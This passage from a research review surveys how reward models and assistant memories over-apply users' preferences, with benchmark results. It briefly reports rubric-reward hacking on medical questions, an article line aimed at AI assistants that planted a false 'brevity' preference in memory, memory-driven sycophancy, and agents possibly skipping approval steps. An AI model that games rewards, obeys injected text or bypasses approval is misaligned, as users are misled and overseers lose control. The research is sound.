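Some people may also have no settled answer to give. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people's judgements in RLHF range from stable preferences, to weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers with no preference behind them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. An assistant could ask important questions twice in different words and treat an answer that changes as weak evidence.

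Recent work has begun to find the conditions on people's preferences by asking about them directly. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) uses a language model to generate the questions. In one example, a person is asked whether they prefer drinks with a meal "cold, hot, or does it depend?" They answer "Cold, always", then add in reply to the next question that the assistant should avoid caffeine after 2 pm. The questions continue until the model judges that it has enough information, and it then writes the preferences as a numbered list of rules.

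This kind of question works well for circumstances that people can easily name. People are less likely to mention that they want a drink only if they still want it when it arrives, because most would think that too obvious to say. Someone who answers "always" may also mean only "in every case I have thought of". A developer who wants to know what should happen after a change of mind probably has to ask explicitly, and neither the drinks dialogue nor CRED's "what if" questions cover this.

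An answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. The assistant has to assume that Ana understands the question and answers sincerely. That is reasonable for a pizza order, but it doesn't resolve every conflict. Suppose she says at five that the pizza should come whatever happens, then tells the assistant at seven to cancel it. She may have forgotten her daughter's dinner, or her daughter may have eaten at a friend's house. The assistant would do best to ask which before cancelling.

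## Does giving a reward model the context, or the scope of the feedback, stop over-application?

Suppose Ana has told her assistant that she wants pizza only on evenings when she works late. Developers can give this condition to the reward model as an input, or they can train the assistant to change its behaviour only where the condition applies. Experiments since 2024 show that both methods help. Both still require deciding whether the condition holds, and much of the remaining error comes from that step.

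### Two sources of error

People's agreement on which of two answers is better can be as low as 65%. Pitis and colleagues think missing context is part of the reason. A prompt describes only part of what someone intends, and each judge fills in the rest differently. They propose specifying the context first, then asking which answer is better in it.

Let p(z | x) be the probability of context z given the prompt x, and let Δ_z be how much better answer y₁ is than answer y₂ in that context. Averaged over contexts, y₁ is better by

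Δ = Σ p(z | x) Δ_z.

Suppose that the reward model's estimate has the same form, with its own probabilities p̂ and its own gaps Δ̂_z. Adding and subtracting Σ p(z | x) Δ̂_z splits the error into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z | x)(Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ (p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)) Δ̂_z.

A sum can't be larger in size than the sizes of its terms added together, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

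The first part is the error in judging answers once the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context, and it grows with how much the context matters.

For Ana, pizza is worth 2 more than no pizza if she works late and 3 less if she is home. If both are equally likely tonight, ordering is worth −0.5 on average. Suppose the reward model's values are nearly right, at 2.2 and −2.8, but it uses a 90% chance that she works late. Its estimate is then 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.7, so the assistant orders. The estimate is too high by 2.2, of which 0.2 comes from the values and 2.0 from the wrong probability. More data about how much Ana likes pizza would barely reduce the error.

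Developers can choose how detailed the contexts are. With no contexts there is nothing to guess, but the reward model has to predict choices from the prompt alone. With a context such as "the preferred answer is y₁", prediction is trivial, but guessing the context is as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that there is a smooth trade-off between these extremes. (The bound takes the probabilities of the contexts as fixed, so it doesn't cover an assistant that can change them by sending Ana a photograph of a pizza.)

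### Contexts that reverse a preference

Pitis and colleagues built the "reasonable preference reversal" datasets, with over 20,000 paired items, to test how well models judge answers when the context is known. The two items in a pair share a prompt and two answers, but their contexts reverse which answer is better. In one pair, the prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer covering nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, while the one covering the economics of the pizza trade is better for a student preparing for a business competition. No model can beat chance without the context, so the score measures only how well a model uses it.

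One version of the data states the context as a criterion for a good answer. Another describes a scenario, from which the model must infer what a good answer would be. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples, mostly from these datasets. They also tested it on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset they had not used for training.

| Accuracy with the context given | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
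|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| People, on 100 items | 97.0% | 95.0% | not tested |

The last column best shows how far the improvement carries over. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reversal data, and Pitis and colleagues accepted rather easy items so that fewer would be ambiguous. The fine-tuned model was also trained on thousands of items of the same kind. On Multifaceted Bench, fine-tuning gained about 11 points, roughly half the gain on scenarios.

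A harsher test added an instruction to prefer bad answers, so a model that followed it should mostly disagree with people's ordinary choices. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the original reward model still agreed with those choices 64.8% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered this to 51.8%, and the best model tested, Llama 3 Instruct 70B, agreed 35.2% of the time. The fine-tuned model agrees with people 77% of the time when it has no context, so reversing all its judgements would have given about 23%.

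In the Chatbot Arena conversations, the gain from adding context also depended on what GPT-4 could see when it guessed the context. When GPT-4 guessed a plausible context from the prompt and the two answers, the accuracy of the fine-tuned model, which was very good at using contexts, rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had picked, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of that increase may be spurious, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can describe the winning answer.

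A single context can also cover many prompts. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the test data, and a few items from the training data, as five invented users would. It then inferred each user's profile from the labelled training items alone. With no profile, the fine-tuned model matched the test labels 52.8% of the time on average. Profiles inferred from 2, 8 and 32 choices raised this to 63.7%, 69.6% and 76.2%, and the true profiles gave 80.3%. They conclude that 16 to 32 choices recover most of the benefit. The gain varied widely between users. With 32 choices, agreement rose from 31.3% to 76.4% for one user but only from 53.0% to 60.5% for another.

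### Criteria for real choices

Researchers soon reused the reversal data. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) used five of its categories, including humour and scientific rigour, to test personalised preference. *MiCRo* (2025), which is about choosing the right mixture of preferences for a context, reproduces an item in which someone asks for a house layout in HTML and CSS. The context for that item is that the answer gives clear, easy instructions for implementing the design, which is a standard for judging answers rather than a fact about the person's circumstances. Ana's assistant has to infer from her working late that she wants pizza, whereas a context like this one states the preference directly.

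Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, used 10,794 comparisons that people had made on the site where the Chatbot Arena data was collected, rather than invented answers. They chose creative and everyday questions, where tastes differ. Two annotators checked 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. Seven ordinary reward models predicted the users' choices only 60% to 69% of the time.

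Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair of answers and write separate criteria favouring each one, so that they could test every comparison in both directions. On new topics, GPT-4.1 picked the right answer 95.7% of the time when the criteria favoured the user's actual choice and 89.3% when they favoured the rejected answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.1% and 83.3%. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to general preferences that the models learned in training. A 4-billion-parameter model that they trained for the task showed no such gap, scoring 97.0% and 97.5%.

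The small model also handled mixed criteria better than GPT-4.1. When Jia and colleagues replaced a minority of the criteria with ones that favoured the other answer, GPT-4.1 fell to 72.1%, while the small model, which was trained on similar mixtures, scored 93.5%.

The best of these results come from a model that reads both answers together and picks the better one. A standard reward model scores one answer at a time. When Jia and colleagues trained the same 4B model that way, with the Bradley–Terry loss, it scored 78.4% and 76.0%. They suggest that a criterion such as "detailed, with in-depth analysis" has no absolute scale and makes sense mainly as a comparison. Developers who want a separate score for each answer can therefore expect less than 97%.

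The criteria are also GPT-4o's guesses about why someone might prefer an answer. The user may have had another reason, and no user expressed the reversed preferences. So the test shows only that a model can match a stated reason to the answer that fits it.

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with labels from a different source. Each reward model gets a principle in words, such as a preference for clear language without jargon, and ranks several answers by it. The benchmark has 50 principles and 1,002 rankings. Four language models judged the answers, and the benchmark kept only the rankings that two human annotators both accepted. Existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles, while a model trained to follow stated principles did much better.

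*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn people's written comments on chatbots' answers into yes-or-no principles, 1,414 of them distinct. Users can give the resulting reward model whichever principle matters to them. A companion benchmark contains 487 pairs of answers in which three people agreed that one answer met a principle and the other did not. These human judgments are better evidence of what people value than a criterion invented by a model. But more than half of the principles are single words, such as "clarity", which cannot express that someone wants clarity only in certain circumstances.

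### When the context is a list of past choices

Users rarely write down criteria, so many personalised reward models receive a list of the user's earlier choices instead. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether the models learn anything from which answer the user chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels throughout the list, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

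The models made some use of the list. On one dataset, adding it raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new examples was only 53%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as what the user had asked about before, and largely missed which answer the user preferred.

Their remedy is to let each past choice change some of the reward model's weights directly. If k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η is a step size, the update is

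W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Swapping the labels reverses the sign of k⁺ − k⁻. The researchers prove that, in a simplified version of the model, it also exactly reverses the effect of the user's history on the gap between two new answers. If the gap is 0.5 without any history and the history adds 1, the gap becomes 1.5 with the true labels and −0.5 with the swapped ones, so the prediction changes. If the gap starts at 2, it becomes 3 with the true labels and 1 with the swapped ones, so the prediction stays the same. A model can therefore use the labels properly and still make some of the same predictions when they are swapped.

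With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of correct predictions. Accuracy on new examples rose from 53% to 75% on one dataset, but only from 51% to 61% on another that simulated more varied users. The users were constructed or simulated, and the models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so larger reward models may make better use of a plain list. The swap test is useful at any size because high accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

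### Weights that don't depend on the occasion

Rubrics are a more structured way to state what matters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ w_k s(c_k, x, y),

where s(c_k, x, y) is the answer's score on criterion c_k and w_k is the weight of that criterion. Consider again the man who wants short answers on his phone and long ones at his desk. If a short answer scores 1 for brevity and 0 for detail, and a long answer scores the reverse, the gap between them is the brevity weight minus the detail weight. That gap should be 1 on his phone and −4 at his desk, which no fixed pair of weights can provide.

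*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how language models weigh attributes when they judge answers, used one set of weights for each source of judgements. It describes context-dependent weights as a natural next step. A developer could instead have a model write a new rubric for every prompt, but that model would have to infer any context missing from the prompt, such as where the man is.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that explicit criteria make a reward easier to audit, but that a system trained on a rubric can exploit its gaps or a judge's mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this on medical questions. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers, training on rubric rewards raised coverage of the rubric by 5.5 points but lowered scores on physicians' criteria by 28.1 points. When the judge came from the same family as the one used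 in training, coverage rose by 17.7 points and scores on physicians' criteria fell by only 8.2.

*AdaPRA* (2026) describes a reward model that receives a rubric and can revise it while judging an agent's work over many steps. The model might add a clause that the rubric's author forgot, such as one for nights when Ana's office serves dinner, but it might also revise a condition that Ana meant to keep.

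### Feedback with a limited scope

Many instructions to assistants are meant for only some situations. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) use the example of a user who asks for no emojis in emails to their boss. If the assistant also drops emojis from messages to friends, it has over-applied the feedback.

Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy given earlier, so that the reward depends on the trained model π and the original model π₀:

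r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, so the penalty for a comparison between a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

L_DPO = −log σ(τ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − τ log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))).

Before training, π equals π₀, so σ(0) is one half and the penalty is 0.69. With τ = 1, making the email without emojis twice as likely and the one with emojis half as likely raises the probability to 80% and lowers the penalty to 0.22. The loss covers only the prompts in the comparisons, so nothing in it stops the change from spreading to other prompts.

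Stephan and colleagues added that restraint in a method called C3PO. It starts from one sentence of feedback, such as a request to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone.

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the feedback might matter.
2. For each category, it writes in-scope prompts, such as a request for a basic queue in Python.
3. It also writes near-scope prompts, which look related but should not trigger the feedback, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
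4. Out-of-scope prompts, such as when the Haitian revolution began, come from an existing dataset.
5. The original model answers every prompt, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.

The revised answers serve as y⁺ and the original in-scope answers as y⁻. The full loss is

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope).

L_SFT is the negative log-probability of the original answer, so the second and third terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, penalise the model for departing from what it would have said before.

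Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They wrote half, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. For 14 pieces, a simple rule could check whether an answer followed the feedback, and GPT-4 judged answers for the other 86. In the table, a high score is good in the first column and bad in the second, which averages near-scope and out-of-scope prompts.

| Method | Following feedback where it applies | Changing behaviour where it doesn't |
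|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus original answers for other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Over-application was 0.503 with the feedback in the prompt and 0.150 with C3PO. The abstract reports a 30% reduction, but the difference between these scores is 0.35, or 70% in relative terms. Adherence was about 17% lower with C3PO. DPO without the two extra terms had the highest over-application of any method, which supports the idea that a model doesn't learn the limits of feedback from examples of where it applies.

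When Stephan and colleagues trained the new model to match the old one's full next-word probabilities on prompts outside the feedback's scope, it followed the feedback much less well where the feedback did apply. They stored each piece of feedback as a small, separate set of added weights, and adding two sets together worked almost as well as using each alone. A developer could perhaps remove one set when the user withdraws that feedback, though Stephan and colleagues did not test this.

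How well C3PO protects a real user from over-application depends on how accurately GPT-4 infers the scope of their feedback. A user who wants no emojis in emails to their boss may or may not want the same for text messages to the boss. The prompts GPT-4 writes settle this, and the user never sees them. The test prompts were generated the same way, so a low over-application score means that the model stayed within the scope GPT-4 inferred. If that scope were wrong, C3PO would train the error into the model and the test would not detect it. In terms of the bound, the error has moved from judging answers to inferring the context.

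The model was also small and dates from 2023. Current assistants may be much better at deciding when feedback in a prompt applies, so the first two rows of the table are a poor guide to their behaviour. The comparison between DPO with and without examples from outside the scope is the more lasting result, because it tests a change in the training data.

### When the wish itself is the condition

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), sorts uses of verbal feedback partly by how long the effect lasts. A correction during a task normally affects only that episode, while feedback used for training affects all later interactions. The survey warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately. However, it does not include keeping feedback within its scope among the field's four main challenges, which it lists as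 feedback quality, tool design, adversarial feedback and the lack of formal guarantees.

Feedback can stay in a model longer than the person wants. Suppose Ana asks for no emojis in emails to her boss because the boss has just lost a parent. C3PO could learn which kinds of prompts her request covers, but it has no rule for when the request expires, so the change would still be in the model's weights a year later.

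The conditions in these experiments concern the qualities of an answer, the purpose of a request, the tastes of a user or the kind of prompt. None of the experiments conditions on whether the person still has the desire. Wang and colleagues come closest when they suggest that future work could adapt to changing preferences while keeping some long-term information about the user. An assistant that tracked every change would still have to determine which earlier wishes should apply after a change.

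The reversal design could test this directly. In both versions of an item, Ana orders a pizza at five and says at seven that she isn't hungry. In one version she had said she wanted it only if she still fancied it, and in the other that it was for her daughter. The assistant should cancel the order in the first version and keep it in the second, so a model that ignored her reason would score 50%.

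A good score would show that the model can apply a stated persistence condition. But people usually leave that condition unstated, so the assistant would have to infer it. C3PO would need a further change, because it sorts prompts by their text. Ana might ask "Is dinner sorted?" both on an evening when she still wants the pizza and on one when she doesn't. C3PO could tell the two evenings apart only if its training examples included what she asked for earlier and some sign of whether she still wants it.

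## Do assistants that remember users tell one-off requests from standing preferences?

Many assistants keep notes about their users. If Ana asks for pizza one Tuesday, her assistant might note that she "likes pizza on Tuesdays" and act on it a week later, even if her request never reaches any training data. Benchmarks from 2026 show that assistants often save such notes too readily, retrieve them for unrelated questions and rely on them too heavily. Error rates differ widely between models, and a few recent models rarely make some of these mistakes.

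### A store of notes beside the trained model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe how most of these memories work. The assistant writes short notes about the user and keeps them in a database. A separate model turns each note and each new question into a list of numbers, v for the note and q for the question. The system then scores every note by its cosine similarity to the question,

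S(q, v) = (q · v)/(‖q‖ ‖v‖),

which is close to 1 when the two texts concern similar things. It places the k highest-scoring notes in front of the question, and the language model answers with both in view. The trained model and its reward stay the same throughout.

Ana's wishes can go wrong when the assistant writes a note, when it retrieves one, and when it applies one.

| Step | A one-off request spreads | A standing preference gets lost |
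|---|---|---|
| Writing | After one order, the assistant saves "likes pizza on Tuesdays" | Ana mentions a nut allergy, and the assistant doesn't save it |
| Retrieval | A note about one pizza comes up when she plans a dinner party | The allergy note doesn't come up when she orders a cake |
| Application | The assistant reads about last week's pizza and orders another | It reads the allergy note and orders an almond cake anyway |

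An error at one step may do no harm if a later step corrects it. For example, an assistant that saved a bad note about pizza could still ignore the note later.

### When a request becomes a note

An assistant can record a one-off request as a standing preference. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), a simulated user asked an assistant for a two-line summary of a news article, and the assistant then wrote notes about the user for later. In 45% of these conversations, GLM-5.3 Flash noted that the user liked brevity, although the user had only asked for one short summary.

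In another version, the article contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro then recorded very short answers without warnings as the user's own preference every time. This error is avoidable, since Claude Haiku 5.5 saved no note about brevity in any of these conversations, even though the user had again asked for two lines.

To test how such notes affect later answers, Cahyono wrote questions about 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three facts that the user needs to know. For example, someone with an attached garage who asks where to run a generator needs a warning about carbon monoxide. GLM's answers left out at least one critical fact 9% of the time with neutral notes, and 27% of the time with a note that the user prefers short, simple answers. After the conversations about the ordinary news article, the figure was 11%. It would have been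 about 17% if the mistaken notes in 45% of those conversations had affected answers as much as the explicit note did. GLM may have worded its own notes more weakly or given them less weight.

Models can also turn a passing remark into a general trait. While discussing a topic such as a dinner menu or a parking form, the user said that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Four of the five models recorded this at least 99% of the time, and Haiku recorded it 78% of the time. In later answers on unrelated topics, four of the five models left out critical facts 5 to 14 percentage points more often. Part of this increase came from having an earlier chat at all, because only DeepSeek showed a clear increase over the same chat without the remark.

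An assistant could instead wait for repeated evidence before it records a lasting preference. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to build the user profiles for a benchmark based on more than a million social media events. An explicit action, such as a like, adds 1 point to a possible preference's score, and an implicit one, such as watching a video nearly to the end, adds 0.5. A long-term preference needs a score of 20 from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term intent needs 3.

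This rule would keep a single pizza order out of Ana's profile, but it would also keep out an allergy she mentioned once. If she ordered pizza on twenty evenings when she worked late, an assistant following the rule could record that she likes pizza without recording that the preference applies when she works late.

### Notes that come up at the wrong time

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users ask about something unrelated to their past conversations. They wrote 1,700 questions for 20 simulated users, whose histories came from LoCoMo, a dataset of long conversations. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The memory systems still retrieved a substantial number of notes for such questions, most with low similarity scores. A system that always returns the closest notes it has will do so even when none of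 them closely matches the question.

A minimum similarity score would remove many of these notes. It would not help with what Hu and colleagues call baiting questions, which resemble the user's interests but aren't about them. For these questions, one memory system retrieved notes with an average similarity of around 80%.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a note's similarity to the query from its admissibility, which is whether the note should influence the answer at all. Their filter, MemGate, is a small neural network that takes the query vector q and the note vector v and produces a mask g, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The system multiplies v by g, number by number, to weaken parts of the note, then ranks notes by the similarity between q and the masked v.

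Suppose the first number in each list stands for food and the second for illness. The real lists have 384 numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning. Last week Ana asked for plain food because she was ill, and her assistant saved a note whose list is (0.6, 0.8). She now asks what to cook for guests, and the list for that question is (1, 0). The similarity between the two lists is 0.6. A mask of (0.1, 1) changes the note's list to (0.06, 0.8) and lowers the similarity to about 0.07, so other notes will probably rank above it.

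In OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, 27.0% of GPT-4o-mini's answers drew on notes from an unrelated part of the user's life. The MemGate filter reduced this to 3.5%, but its only inputs are the question and the note. If Ana asks what she should have for dinner, the note applies only if she is still ill, and the two texts might not include that information.

### Notes that count for too much

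*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) examined how models apply remembered preferences, separately from how they write and retrieve them. Its benchmark, RPEval, gives the model a question and a preference, and the model must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it to support the answer alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. The table gives the share of correct decisions for each type of case.

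| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models failed even though the prompt told them to judge whether the preference applied. With several preferences at once, people classified all of them correctly 73% of the time and the models 2% to 6% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences because they attend more strongly to context. However, the smallest model scored lowest at ignoring them, so capability can't be the whole explanation. Newer models may do better than these four.

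Hu and colleagues found the same tendency in written answers. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding unnecessary personal references when it had no memory, and between 38 and 78 with the four memory systems. After adjusting for length, the models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention measures how much a model draws on each piece of text as it writes. Overall scores fell by 26% to 61% across all the models and memory systems, but they cover more than over-application, because about half of the questions test whether the assistant gives similar answers to different questions.

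Storing a user's beliefs can also make an assistant too agreeable. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 200 questions where agreeing with the user's recorded views would produce a worse answer. They report an average failure rate of 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it, depending on the memory system, though averaging their figures for individual models gives about 40% to 45% with memory. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of memory system. With memory, GPT-5.1's failure rate rose from 2.5% to about 8%, while Qwen-3-8B's rose from 30.5% to between 76.5% and 90%.

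The same study tested whether notes about a user's personality change the settings an agent chooses when it operates software. For example, an impatient user's agent might skip an approval step. Averaged over the models, failures rose from about 39% without memory to between 61% and 76% with it. The paper's introduction gives a much lower baseline of 5.1%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. If the increase is real, a note that Ana hates being asked twice could lead her assistant to pay for an order without checking with her.

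An assistant can apply a sincere, lasting preference too broadly. When Cahyono added the note about short, simple answers, the share of answers that left out a critical fact rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers had room for critical facts, since Gemini included a safety warning about the generator in a 23-word answer.

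The note about short answers also led the models to choose for users more often, although wanting a short answer is different from wanting the assistant to decide. In twenty of the scenarios, the choice depended on the user's own priorities, such as which of two kinds of life insurance to buy. The models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 0% to 3% of answers with neutral notes and in 3% to 38% with the note about short answers.

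Cahyono tried two remedies on users whose notes described them as anxious and fond of brevity, and who had also asked the assistant to keep things simple. The first was an instruction never to omit important information and to admit when details were missing. It reduced silent omissions to 2–8% of answers, but much of the information was still missing. Gemini's answers lacked a critical fact 58% of the time, down from 68%. The second remedy limited the preference to the style of the answer by having the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, then simplify. This restored more of the content than the instruction did in four of the five models.

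Feng and colleagues instead infer what the user means from how they put the question. For a possible intention i, a question q and the notes m, their method uses Bayes' rule:

P(i | m, q) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m).

In their example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. Suppose the note alone makes it 70% likely that they want rhythmic music (the numbers here are invented). Suppose also that people who want rhythmic music would phrase their request this way 5% of the time, and people who want something calm would do so 60% of the time. The chance that this person wants rhythmic music then falls to 0.035/(0.035 + 0.18), or about 16%.

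Feng and colleagues report that the method improved intention identification by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases they collected from a commercial assistant. The method depends on a clue in the wording, and "Is dinner sorted?" contains none about whether Ana still wants pizza.

A model may carry out a standing preference incorrectly even when the note states the condition. *TAPS* (Taktasheva and Dalton, 2025) tested standing instructions such as choosing New York whenever the user is looking for events. Each model received only the instructions relevant to the request and had to produce the right commands for a booking service. GPT-4o got every detail right 50.4% of the time. This is weak evidence about current assistants, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and some of its errors were only in the format of dates and times.

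### Deciding what to keep

The simplest way to improve an assistant's notes about a user is to give it a rule for what to record. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose planner is instructed to save lasting preferences in the user's profile and leave temporary ones in the current conversation. A user who asks for no salt this time should then get salt at the next meal. After the conversation, a second program reviews it using the same rule and adds anything the planner missed. If the user withdraws a preference, the system removes it from the profile.

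This is the distinction Ana needs, but the rule relies on a language model to identify which requests are temporary. Wang and colleagues mainly report results on physical reliability. The full system reduced the rate of safety violations from 52.6% to 6.1%, and refined recovery skills raised successful recoveries from 13% to 80%. Those figures don't measure how often the planner correctly separated temporary requests from standing preferences.

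The cinema-booking assistant in *MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) records a preference only when a user puts it into words. Selecting an option doesn't count, because users have to select something to reach the next screen. The assistant treats a wish as hard if the user says "must" or "only", and as soft if the user says "prefer" or "ideally" or if the wording is unclear. Each record also lists the stages of the booking to which the wish applies, and a new wish updates any old one it conflicts with.

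In an experiment with 33 people, Lee and colleagues compared this assistant with one that had no such memory. With this assistant, people's final bookings left fewer hard preferences unmet, and they made fewer selections along the way that went against what they had said. Success rates and completion times did not differ significantly. The assistant also rearranged the screen and suggested when to go back a step, so the experiment can't show how much the recording rule contributed. The memory lasts for one session, so a wish about Friday's film doesn't affect a later booking, but people have to repeat their lasting preferences.

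An assistant can also let old notes fade, but frequency and recency are poor guides to how long someone meant a request to last. Suppose an assistant keeps a score for pizza and updates it every evening to 0.8 times the old score, plus 0.2 if Ana ordered one. A single order raises the score from 0 to 0.2, and ten evenings without pizza bring it down to about 0.02. That suits a craving, but an allergy she mentioned once would fade just as quickly.

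In *PSPA-BENCH*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared phone agents whose memory lasts for one task with agents that keep it across tasks. After testing 11 agents, they concluded that persistent memory is essential for adapting to a user over time. Even on single tasks, the best agents completed only about 62% of the preference-dependent steps in simple tasks and 44% in complex ones. The long-term scores measure how much an agent improves between an earlier task and a later one. They give credit for useful memory, but no separate score measures whether an agent stops following a preference that no longer applies.

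An unsure assistant could ask, "Just tonight, or every Tuesday?" Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that Ana wants pizza every week. As before, a wanted pizza is worth 1.5 and an unwanted one −3. Ordering every Tuesday without asking would be worth 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.1 a week, so without an answer the assistant should order nothing. If it asked, it would order only if Ana wanted pizza every week, which is worth 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 a week on average. Over ten weeks, asking is worth 3, minus the annoyance to Ana of being asked.

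Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, found that assistants rarely discover standing rules by asking. They gave 20 simulated users a total of 284 hidden rules, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The assistant first helped with everyday tasks and could ask about such rules. Later it had to act alone, for instance by answering an invitation. Telling the assistant the relevant rule raised its success rate by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points across eight models. Prompting it to ask achieved at most 15.5% of that gain.

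The gap is large partly because Wu and colleagues kept only rules that an agent wouldn't guess and tasks that an agent without the rule usually failed. The simulated users also never volunteered their rules, though many real people would. The more reliable finding is that general advice to ask questions did little to help the agents find the right questions. Each test depends on a rule that the agent should apply, so an agent would lose no points for turning every answer into a permanent rule.

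### Forgetting what should have lasted

An assistant could avoid over-application by remembering nothing. Assistants with no memory score best on OP-Bench, so Hu and colleagues also measured how well each memory system recalled facts about the user in LoCoMo. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Memory system | Avoiding over-personalisation | Recalling facts about the user |
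|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | not tested |
| Plain retrieval | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemOS | 41.9 | 77.9 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 56.8 |

MemOS recalled far more than plain retrieval but also over-personalised more. Higher recall doesn't always come with more over-personalisation, though, since MemOS did better than MemU on both measures and Mem0 did badly on both. Mem0's recall was so low that it may reflect how the system was set up.

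Hu and colleagues then tried five ways of checking or condensing the retrieved notes before the model answered. The methods that reduced over-personalisation most (by up to 20%) often reduced recall too (by up to 8.5%). Methods that preserved recall reduced over-personalisation by at most 6.7%. MemGate seems to avoid this trade-off. It reduced the use of unrelated notes in OpenClaw, and GPT-4o-mini's score on LoCoMo rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. One likely reason is that its training penalised it for weakening notes it should have let through.

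RPEval also scores both errors. Models that were given a user's preference seldom failed to use it when they should have, and much more often used it when they should not have. Failures can also occur before this stage, as with the agents that never learned their users' rules. *ACCORD* (2026) reports that even within a single session, when some of a user's preferences formed or changed during the conversation, the best of five models satisfied all of them less than 30% of the time.

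These tests mostly concern facts and preferences that remain true. A temporary preference needs to be tested both while it holds and after it ends. In one PersonaMem-v3 task, an assistant ranks social media posts before and after a short-term interest, such as one tied to a trip, should have expired. Another task checks whether the assistant still follows an instruction to show less of some topic after one day, three days and a week. An assistant can't pass both tasks by keeping everything or by forgetting everything.

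Jiang and colleagues report that adding a memory system increased over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others. The dates on which their users' preferences expire come from constructed profiles. A real person may still enjoy posts about Lisbon long after the holiday, and a test that relied on the expected end date would mark an assistant wrong for noticing this.

### What this means for learned rewards

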